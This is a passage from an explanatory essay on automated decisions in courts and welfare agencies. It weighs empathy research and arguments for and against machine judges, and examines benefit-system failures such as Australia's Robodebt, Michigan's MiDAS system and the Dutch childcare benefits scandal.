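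Both sides also have to consent. If the creditor could choose alone, the debtor would lose a human judge without agreeing to it. However, a debtor who benefits from delay has good reason to refuse the machine, and the creditor then has to keep waiting for a judge. The GDPR normally lets people withdraw consent at any time, but a court can't let the loser withdraw after seeing the result. A workable law would need to set a deadline for withdrawing that falls before the decision and leaves time to get advice.

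Some people, such as the baby in care proceedings, can't consent at all. Her parents can't safely choose for her when the question is whether they are harming her. An unconscious patient can't agree to a machine's decision about life support. Those cases also engage the rights to family life and to life, under Articles 8 and 2 of the Convention. The two children in *FJL v TGO* could not waive anything in their parents' dispute. According to the GDPR's preamble, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child.

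A defendant held in prison before trial may understand exactly what a machine sentence would involve, but if accepting one would get him out tomorrow and a judge can't see him for four months, he is in much the same position as the Belgian butcher. The public also has an interest in how courts punish crime, which the defendant can't waive.

### A right to a human decision

Since consent can't protect everyone, some lawyers want a right that doesn't depend on it. Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, argued for one in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023). In Oxford, Vos suggested a narrower right to "material human consideration", which depends on the need for empathy. Either right would go further than the British safeguards, which usually bring in a human only after the machine has decided and the person has complained.

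Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had already argued against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered whether such a right could be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, by the quality of the state's reasoning, or by harm to others, and found none of these sufficient. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", within the limits of what machines can technically do.

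An outsider can check whether a risk score is well calibrated by comparing its percentages with what later happened, so Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would probably protect people better than a hurried official would. That right is much less useful for Ruth's overpayment, where the office has discretion and no later event will show a correct amount. A right to a human decision is easier to defend where the law leaves the office a choice than where a machine can be shown to be right more often than a person.

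Neither Britain nor New Zealand has settled which kinds of public decision should carry such a right. In England and Wales, the Law Commission says that developing a coherent framework for automated public decisions is arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It considers judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body's decision in court, poorly suited to examining automated decisions. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists its project on automated decisions among 20 under way in April. The Commission could recommend one general framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

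New Zealand's government asked for a similar review in April. Mark Hickford, president of the New Zealand Law Commission, said in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) that the lack of a clear framework risks poor practice and can make agencies needlessly wary of useful systems. The review covers systems that score, sort or recommend as well as those that decide, but the Commission hasn't assumed they all need the same rules. The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028.

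Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* describes *Yorston v Attorney General* (2026), a New Zealand case about errors in an automated report of criminal convictions. The Court of Appeal rejected an argument that judges couldn't review the errors because an automated system had made them. Retrieving the report was an exercise of executive power, and the Ministry of Justice had to answer for it.

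## What empathy adds to a decision, and the case for leaving it out

Vos's proposed right to human consideration covers decisions that need empathy, so anyone applying it would have to know what empathy does for a decision. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, divide empathy into sharing someone's feelings, working out what they think or feel, and caring enough to want to reduce their suffering. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a fraudster may be very good at working out what a lonely pensioner feels without caring about their suffering.

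In Ruth's case, an official's empathy might help in three ways. It might lead the official to relevant facts, and it might show Ruth that somebody has listened to her. The official may also have a right to judge Ruth that a machine lacks, because the official could one day be in Ruth's position. Experiments can test the first two claims, but they can't settle the third, which is about who ought to have power over Ruth.

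### Learning the facts

Paul stayed on at Ruth's after his flat had dried out, and the reason isn't in the file. An official who can imagine moving back into a flooded flat might ask about mould or an insurer who won't pay. If the official asks gently, Ruth might admit that she is afraid to be alone at night, which no form would have covered.

But someone who understands Ruth better won't necessarily judge her case more accurately. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, with forecasts from simple formulas. The formulas matched or beat the experts in almost all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found the formulas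 about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, where we might expect empathy to help most.

One likely reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while the weight a person gives it varies with mood, tiredness and the previous case.

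Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Paul's flood may be a similar exception, but officials can easily see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 30% of them wrong. An official who reverses 50 of them improves the results only if more than 25 of those 50 were wrong. If she picked the 50 at random, about 15 would be wrong. So she has to be good at recognising exceptions, and strong feelings about a case don't show that she is.

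These studies have two relevant limits. They mostly tested how well people and formulas combined facts, which people had often gathered. The findings are therefore compatible with having a sympathetic official interview Ruth, even if a formula weighs her answers. The studies also checked forecasts against what later happened, so they don't apply to Ruth's repayment, which has no correct amount to check against.

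Predicting a judge's decision is a different task again. Simple models have beaten lawyers at predicting the US Supreme Court's decisions, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In the best-known contest, which covered the court's 2002 term, a model got 75% of the outcomes right and the legal experts got 59%. The model's predictions could help a client anticipate the likely ruling, but judges couldn't use them to work out whether that ruling was right.

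### Empathy and favouritism

Even where there is no correct answer to predict, empathy can lead decision-makers to treat people less equally. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling what another person feels, which people do more readily for those who are close to them, attractive or similar to themselves.

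One experiment he draws on, a 1995 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues, involved a decision much like those officials make. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a fictitious ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of other suffering children whose stories they hadn't heard and who might need it more or have waited longer. About three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

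Ruth might benefit from the same effect. If she reminds the official of her own mother, the official might reclaim only £500 from her, but the full £1,500 from a surly young man with the same savings and excuse. Both outcomes are lawful, so the young man would find it hard to challenge his, and he would probably never know about Ruth.

Bloom wants people to care about others' welfare and to reason about how to improve it, without trying to feel their pain. An official could follow his advice and still work hard to find out how the young man sees his situation. She may need to work harder with him than with Ruth, because she already understands people like her mother. Bloom's argument is a good reason not to let officials act on whatever sympathy they happen to feel, but it isn't a reason to avoid training them to understand people they don't naturally warm to.

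Replacing the official with a machine might not remove the favouritism either. A model trained on the office's past decisions could learn to be lenient with the kinds of people officials had liked.

### Feeling heard by a machine

Experiments with written replies suggest that a machine can also make Ruth feel heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, and rated the replies' compassion from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers on a crisis helpline. Those replies averaged 3.47 and ChatGPT's averaged 4.08. ChatGPT's lead was 0.83 points when participants didn't know who had written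 each reply, and 0.38 points when they did.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were reading about other people's troubles, and the people who had those troubles might have reacted differently. Medical studies come a little closer to real use. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real patients' questions without knowing the source. ChatGPT's answers scored 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, and the doctors' scored 2.70. Across the review's eight studies of empathy, the models generally did as well as the doctors or better, though one study found no significant difference.

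A decision letter would normally have to say that it came from a machine, and people respond differently when they know that. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies to participants' own emotional situations, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, though they valued them somewhat less if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) gives the effect in the first study as 0.34 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a "human" reply would be higher than one of an "AI" reply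 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

People value both the words of an empathetic reply and the belief that someone meant them. In three experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time, yet gave higher ratings to the AI replies they did receive. The AI replies scored nearly a full point higher on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the human replies came from crisis responders or from people whom researchers had picked for their empathy.

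None of these replies involved a decision. The person who wrote to the grieving son had no power over him, but the office that writes to Ruth is taking £50 a week from her. A warm letter could harm her if it made her less likely to appeal. In the earlier example, a machine made 80 errors per 1,000 decisions, and about 67 remained uncorrected after appeals. If kinder letters cut the appeal rate from 20% to 10%, about 74 would remain. The office would receive fewer complaints, and its managers might conclude that its decisions had improved.

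### Whether a hearing makes a machine seem fair

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought court decisions were distinct from other ways of settling things because the people affected could present evidence and reasoned arguments. For Fuller, being heard meant that an argument could change the outcome, and a kind tone wouldn't be enough.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters to the public. Their American participants read about John Smith, aged 25, who was denied what he asked for in every version. He wanted either a refund on a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, which carried five to fifteen years. For each of these three stories, the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning, making 24 versions in total. In the algorithm's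 hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer overall, but a hearing or understandable reasoning made both kinds of proceeding seem fairer. In some circumstances, participants rated an algorithm that offered one of these about as fair as a human who didn't. A human judge could hold a hearing too, but in small disputes a court may have no judges to spare for one, while a machine could question both sides for as long as they liked.

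Surprisingly, the gap seemed to come mainly from participants' doubts about whether the algorithm would be accurate and thorough, even though the stories had described both decision-makers as highly competent. Doubts about whether John had been able to express his views, or whether the decision-maker understood them, mattered less. If this is right, evidence of accuracy might persuade people more effectively than simulated empathy. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of answers about a fictional man, and someone actually facing such a decision might care more about being understood.

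An office can also check whether hearing from claimants affects its decisions. It could take 1,000 files, remove each claimant's letter and run the system again. If no outcome changed, either the letters contained nothing relevant or the system wasn't using them. A reviewer who read some of the letters could probably tell which.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Even if a machine found the facts more accurately than any official and left claimants feeling that it had listened, something might still be missing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* lists shared vulnerability and physical presence among the aspects of empathy that may remain uniquely human. Two American law professors offer a reason why shared vulnerability might matter in a court.

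Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to become as accurate as people, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that doesn't depend on accuracy. They find it in democratic equality, which they think requires that those who make decisions also be subject to such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense swap places. They say the law will therefore be ready for robot judges when there are also robot defendants. A judge who could be in the defendant's place can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and a society whose members judge one another in this way governs itself. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members leave court as ordinary citizens whom another jury could try.

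The role-reversal argument works only if it means that the same law binds the judge, not that she is likely to end up on trial herself. Many judges are very unlike the people they judge, and one with a secure salary and a paid-off house will almost certainly never stand trial for shoplifting food. If role reversal had to be likely, most judges would be disqualified, and experienced shoplifters would be the best people to try shoplifters. On the weaker reading, a judge can try people whose lives are nothing like hers, because another judge could convict her if she stole. This reading still rules out a machine as a judge, because no court could send it to prison.

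The weaker reading doesn't fit every kind of case. A judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a judge of 60 can't be taken into care, although she was once a child and may be a parent. Few people would conclude that they have no right to hear deportation appeals or care cases. A defender could reply that the judge is at least vulnerable in similar ways, since she too could lose her home or her family. Or the defender could accept that deportation is less democratic than other decisions. That isn't absurd, because the people it affects usually can't vote for the legislators who made the law.

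A judge who is bound by the same law as the defendant may never think about that fact. Role-reversibility, the possibility that the judge could one day be judged under the same law, might be valuable because it makes judges more careful. That is a claim about behaviour, and Bloom's evidence suggests that judges would be most careful with people like themselves. A stronger argument is that nobody should hold power over others while being exempt from it. This argument is about equality and doesn't depend on empathy, because a cold judge meets the requirement as well as a kind one.

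It also needn't apply equally to every part of a decision. The legislators who set Ruth's pension rate will grow old themselves, so people who could be in her place have already made that choice, and the computer only carries it out. But nobody has yet decided how much of the £1,500 she should repay, so if equality requires a human anywhere in her claim, it requires one to make that decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently, and that it may be necessary only when humans judge humans. One such end might be to stop a privileged group from imposing burdens that it never bears. A machine belongs to no group, but the people who write its instructions do, and some of them may be exempt from its decisions in practice. A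 minister who never expects to claim benefits could make the system harsher for everyone who does. The reply would be more convincing for a machine whose instructions an elected body had debated in public.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated. This claim matters most in sentencing.

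### Volokh's test

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks we should evaluate a judge by the work it produces. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) imagines software that regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions. A panel of people would compare the opinions, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). If the software's makers can protect it from hacking, Volokh sees no objection in principle to making it a judge, even though no human judgment lies behind its opinions. He asks only that it do at least as well as human judges, since nobody requires human judges to be perfect.

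Much of the case for leaving empathy out is hard to answer. Litigants have never been able to see into a human judge's mind, or needed to. They receive an outcome and some reasons, and if both are better from a machine, a losing party who insists on a human is asking for a worse judgment. Someone with a good case may lose because the judge was tired or disliked her, and it would be no comfort to her that the judge had an inner life.

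Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even when a machine correctly predicts what a good judge would decide, its prediction comes from correlations between features of legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. The litigant would get the right answer for reasons unrelated to why it was right. Volokh could reply that the written opinion gives proper legal reasons that anyone can check. The objection still has some force in unusual cases, where past patterns may mislead the machine and its opinion may still read just as well.

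A more practical problem is that the competition rewards persuasion. As Vos told his Durham audience, machines have produced equally compelling reasons for opposite outcomes. Suppose a model writes two excellent opinions, one finding that Ruth and Paul are a couple and one finding that they aren't. Either could win, yet one is wrong. The panel would also need to test the outcomes, by changing facts that shouldn't matter and checking that the result stays the same. A model that passed both tests would be a serious candidate for deciding questions with a right answer, though not for choosing how much Ruth should repay.

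### What people would accept

The public seems to accept AI for some uses and reject it for others. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, while 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The 70% figure includes support for even a small role, so it doesn't show that as many would let a machine stop someone's benefit. Most respondents also probably didn't expect to be caught by the fraud searches themselves.

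Daniel Cameron, a research director at the polling company Ipsos, described a similar mixture of views in Britain, saying that the public "loves surveillance" but is very concerned about AI replacing human judgment. He was speaking alongside Lord Reed at a Supreme Court event for students in February 2026, which Botsford reported in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*. Reed asked the students whether they would trust the legal process if they lost a dispute over a child because AI had decided it. He suspected that they wouldn't. He also mentioned the court's 87-page judgment on the legal meaning of "woman", a question with "no mathematical solution".

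The remark about mathematics is a stronger objection to a fixed program than to a language model, which could write 87 pages on the subject. Reed's point about trust is harder to dismiss. He was right to ask about the losing side, because winners rarely complain about how they won. But some parents who lose a child in court distrust the human judge too, so the question is how much worse a machine would be. The John Smith experiments suggest that it would be worse and that a hearing would help, although none of their stories involved a child.

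In Sydney, Vos predicted that litigants would gain confidence in machines once these proved at least as reliable as people, Legal Cheek reported. He also thought that people would accept machines for small disputes "on economic grounds". Good evidence that a machine is accurate gives people a reason to trust it, but the plumber who can't afford to wait for a judge may accept the machine without trusting it.

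Genuine acceptance still matters. If the law lets two businesses choose how to settle a dispute, their informed preference for a machine is a good reason to let them use one. Acceptance also matters to the state, since research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

But a majority's approval can't show that a system is accurate, and it can't waive the rights of the people the system treats badly. If a fraud detector wrongly accuses 2% of claimants, the other 98% may be satisfied with it. Public dislike doesn't show that a machine is worse, either, since the participants who doubted John's algorithm had no evidence that it made more mistakes. To find out whether public acceptance is meaningful, an agency would have to tell people the system's error rates, then ask those who had been through the process, and report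 separately the answers of those who were decided against.

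## Pensions and social security benefits

Vos placed benefit calculations at the end of his spectrum where he expected people to be comfortable with machines, and several countries have now let machines decide benefit claims for long enough to test that expectation. Routine awards have mostly gone well, but some of the worst failures of automated government have also come from benefit offices, and the best known of them involved simple arithmetic.

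### Awards that machines already make

A Swedish parent who misses work to look after a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit from Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, which began automating the benefit in 2005. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes the process. If the available information satisfies every rule, the system approves and pays the claim. If a rule isn't met or information is missing, the case goes to a caseworker, so a person considers the claim before any refusal. The caseworker sees why the system referred it and either completes the file or decides the claim.

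The share that machines decide varies greatly between benefits, according to Försäkringskassan's *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026).

| Decision | Share decided by machine |
|---|---|
| Dental care support | About 99% |
| Final settlement of housing allowance | About 90% |
| Parental benefit | About 74% |
| Temporary parental benefit | About 70% |
| New claims for housing allowance | None |
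| Compensation for lasting loss of work capacity | None |
| Reviews requested by dissatisfied claimants | None |

Dentists report treatments electronically, so the agency rarely has to establish what happened. Deciding whether someone has permanently lost the capacity to work requires judgment, and those claims took 136 days on average in January 2026. Reviews took 51 days. The Swedish social insurance inspectorate found that machines could do more, but that the design of the benefit rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and old computer systems limit how much, according to Försäkringskassan's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026).

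Finland's benefits agency, Kela, automates a decision only if the facts are beyond dispute, and it uses no machine learning. The automated decisions include those on child benefit and the maternity grant, and stopping a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died. According to Quinn (2026), in *Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive*, a collection of translated Finnish news, machines make about 20% of Kela's decisions, and a new system costing almost €600 million should raise this to about 80%.

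Kela can automatically refuse social assistance, the benefit of last resort, if the applicant hasn't sent bank statements and nothing else rules out automatic processing. It is easy to establish that the statements are missing, but the applicant may have failed to send them because she was in hospital or couldn't use the website, and people in her position are among those who most need the money. Kela could get the records itself, but Privacy International's *New Finnish Social Welfare Laws Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2026) objects to a reform that lets the agency obtain claimants' financial data without their consent. Agencies that automate decisions will keep having to choose between asking claimants for information and getting it elsewhere.

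### How often the awards are wrong

Official error rates exist for whole benefits, but rarely for the automated decisions within them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated that in the year to March 2025, overpayments made up well under 1% of State Pension spending and nearly 10% of spending on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A pension depends mainly on age and a contribution record, while Universal Credit depends on rent, savings, earnings and who lives in the household, all of which can change from month to month. Machines and people both work on both benefits, so the difference in overpayments doesn't show which of them makes more errors.

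A Swedish government commission, Delegationen för korrekta utbetalningar från välfärdssystemen, traced the causes of incorrect payments. Its report *Digitalisering och AI för korrekta utbetalningar från välfärdssystemen* (2019) attributes about three in every four wrongly paid kronor to incorrect information, and just under 5% of wrong payments to mistaken assessments or decisions. Automation therefore had little scope to make payments more accurate by applying the rules more consistently. It may even have made them less accurate, because no caseworker looked at the automated cases and false statements were likely to go unnoticed. Several agencies weren't monitoring the quality of their automated processes, which helps explain why error rates for those processes are hard to find.

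The facts behind an award can also go out of date. *Ändrade förhållanden* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, criticised the handling of changed circumstances in sickness compensation and housing supplements as inefficient.

### Robodebt

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's government tried to find benefit overpayments by comparing two sets of records. It looked as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator. The benefits office held the income that people had reported each fortnight, and the tax office held what employers said they had paid, often as one figure for the year. If the tax figure was higher, the person might have underreported their income.

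Officials had made such comparisons before, but had usually asked employers for the missing details. Robodebt replaced that step with income averaging. If the person didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives A$26,000/26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She correctly reported zero income for those fortnights, but the system's average makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

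The size of the false debt depends on the income test. In a simplified version, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$150 of income does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 would entitle Mia to 600 − 0.5 × 850 = A$175, so the system would calculate that the office had overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight.

| Earnings over the year | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
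|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight, on benefit all year | A$4,550 | A$4,550 | None |
| Mia: A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while on benefit | A$7,800 | A$2,275 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights, on benefit all year | A$7,800 | A$4,550 | A$3,250 |

Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone who earned nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, and reported neither, should have been paid A$75 less in the second fortnight. Averaging puts her income at A$150 in both fortnights, so no overpayment shows up.

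Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which few people who move on and off benefits have. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert describing their report for the later royal commission thought students were especially exposed to errors because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

An annual income figure can be appropriate when the law sets an annual limit. Kela uses annual records to propose automatically that students repay some of their financial aid if their income exceeds such a limit. Annual figures were wrong for the Australian calculations because the law there assessed income by the fortnight.

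### Who had to prove what

The department asked people to explain the discrepancy, and treated the average as their income if they didn't. The inaccurate estimates would have done less harm if the department had used them only as a reason to make inquiries. Australian law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice people had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old from employers that had since closed.

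Some people never received the letters because they were sent to old addresses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters omitted the phone number of the department's compliance helpline. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of discrepancies its staff had previously handled in a year.

People who appealed could win, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Those decisions were unpublished and bound the department only in the individual case. The department didn't appeal to a court, where it would have risked a public ruling. It could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method on thousands of others. The right of appeal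 that Vos thought would reassure people therefore helped some of them but didn't correct the error for everyone else.

In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was invalid because averaging alone was not enough evidence for it. An official who relied on the same average would also have lacked evidence. The objection was not that a computer had made the decision, since Australian law already treated a program's decision as the department's own.

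### What it cost

According to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in Robodebt debts against about 433,000 people and pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims.

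The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way would need new legislation, and that the proposal ministers approved in 2015 left this out. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the information regulator, two of the bodies that might have stopped the scheme.

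The compensation came in two stages. After the government agreed in 2020 to reduce the debts to zero, the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this money as interest for people who had paid debts they didn't owe. After the royal commission revealed what officials had known, the class action's lawyers appealed against their own settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court also set aside part of its 2021 decision (Federal Court of Australia, 2026).

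The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put total redress at about A$2.4 billion, for a scheme that ministers had promoted as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. The total is larger than the government's outlay because it includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, some of which nobody had ever paid. Even so, checking with each employer would have cost much less.

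Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice been chased for a debt of more than A$14,000. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who hadn't registered by 6 March 2026 would get nothing. The remedy therefore required people to answer a letter, even though the scheme had harmed many of them because they hadn't answered an earlier one. Fewer than a third of the 433,000 people with Robodebt debts registered, though not all of them necessarily qualified.

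### A lawful rule that misread pay dates

Universal Credit had nearly the opposite fault to Robodebt. It counts income in monthly assessment periods, using the date an employer pays. Danielle Johnson's monthly pay day fell close to the end of her period. When a weekend or bank holiday moved the pay day, two months' wages could fall in one period and none in the next.

This cost her money because some claimants may earn a certain amount each month before their benefit falls. Suppose the allowance is £300, the benefit falls by 60p for each pound above it, and a mother earns £1,000 a month. If one wage arrives in each of two months, she loses 2 × 0.6 × 700 = £840 in benefit. If both arrive in the same month, she loses 0.6 × 1,700 = £1,020. She is £180 worse off because she can't use her allowance in the month without wages.

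In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the department was applying its regulations as written. But tens of thousands of people may have had the same problem, and the court held that the minister had acted irrationally by not fixing it. The department then changed the regulations so that officials could move a payment into a different period.

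The program had worked as designed, on accurate data, and a test against the regulations would have found no error. An official calculating by hand would have reached the same figure. She might have noticed that it made no sense, but she couldn't lawfully have changed it until the rule changed.

### Accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a much more serious kind of decision. Its MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, compared what workers and employers had reported. When the records conflicted, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, or gave an answer the system treated as suspicious, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud with no human involved. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly across weeks in which they had earned different amounts.

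The penalty was four times the overpayment, and the worker also had to repay the overpayment itself. A worker accused of wrongly claiming US$2,000 could owe US$10,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records can't show what anyone intended. The employer may have made the mistake, or the worker may have misunderstood the form. A review the agency finished in 2017 concluded that 85% of its 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases that a computer had flagged, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different sorts of case, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. The state agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

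### A model that chose whom to investigate

From 2013, the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used a model trained on past cases to score benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. In this report's terms, the model only informed the officials, as SyRI did.

The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received a high-risk case weren't told why the model had selected it, so they had little basis for checking the score. Parents under investigation often lost their payments while they tried to prove they were entitled to them.

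Small mistakes could then lead to large debts. For years, the authority and the courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they couldn't show they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. A parent who received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution could owe all €10,000. The highest administrative court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

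The model was only partly to blame. Officials had also targeted whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency under suspicion, and judges upheld the harsh repayments. The consequences of being investigated made the biased selection more damaging, since being chosen unfairly would have been an annoyance if an investigation had meant a polite phone call.

### Sweden's suspended model

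Försäkringskassan uses an ordinary program to approve about 70% of claims for temporary parental benefit. It also used machine learning to choose which claims to investigate. In November 2024, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis that found the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The agency disputed the criticism and, according to Computer Weekly, said that revealing how the system worked could help people avoid detection. It suspended the model in 2025.

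One agency was running two systems on the same benefit. The payment program applied published conditions and left doubtful claims to a person. Claimants whom the risk model marked as suspicious couldn't find out why, or even easily learn that they had been marked.

The agency still uses risk profiles. One compares sick pay with employers' reports of what they paid each person, and selects cases in which the two overlap and don't match. Such a mismatch is a more specific reason for suspicion than a resemblance to people who made mistakes before, and the claimant can respond to it. The agency is also piloting a profile aimed at the 8% of people it believes are responsible for 80% of deliberate overpayments. It says the pilot has produced larger recoveries and more police reports than its ordinary checks. Those results show that the profile finds some real cases. To learn whether it is fair,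 the agency would also have to investigate some people the profile didn't select.

### Mistakes without machines

Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, with errors going back to 1985. Many were women who should have received more when their husbands retired or died. The auditors blamed complicated rules, old computer systems and a heavy reliance on staff to review cases by hand. Over several decades, many caseworkers failed to notice changes in pensioners' lives or to remember how those changes affected their pensions.

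A machine would probably have handled the widows' pensions better than people did, because deaths are registered, their dates aren't in dispute, and the law sets what a widow should get. The choice to keep people in charge of this work cost the widows a lot of money. Many of these pensioners also had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the right to appeal was of little use to them.

### Where each part of the decision belongs

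The scandals and the successes used similar technology. Robodebt was a fixed program, the most transparent of the three kinds of system, and anyone who knew the formula could show why it was wrong. But unlike in Swedish dental support, the office didn't know the facts and used a program to fill them in. Calculation is safe to automate when the facts are agreed and the rule is lawful, but much less safe when the program is also used to infer the facts, accuse someone of fraud or create a debt.

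It also matters whether a decision awards or stops a benefit. The state can often recover money it awarded by mistake, but wrongly stopping payments can leave someone unable to pay the rent within days.

| Part of the decision | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|
| Calculating a pension or benefit from agreed facts | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Approving a claim that meets every condition | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
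| Applying an undisputed change, such as a widow's increase | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Stopping a benefit because the claimant hasn't replied | Machine recommends and human decides |
| Deciding a disputed fact, such as whether Ruth and Paul are a couple | Machine informs |
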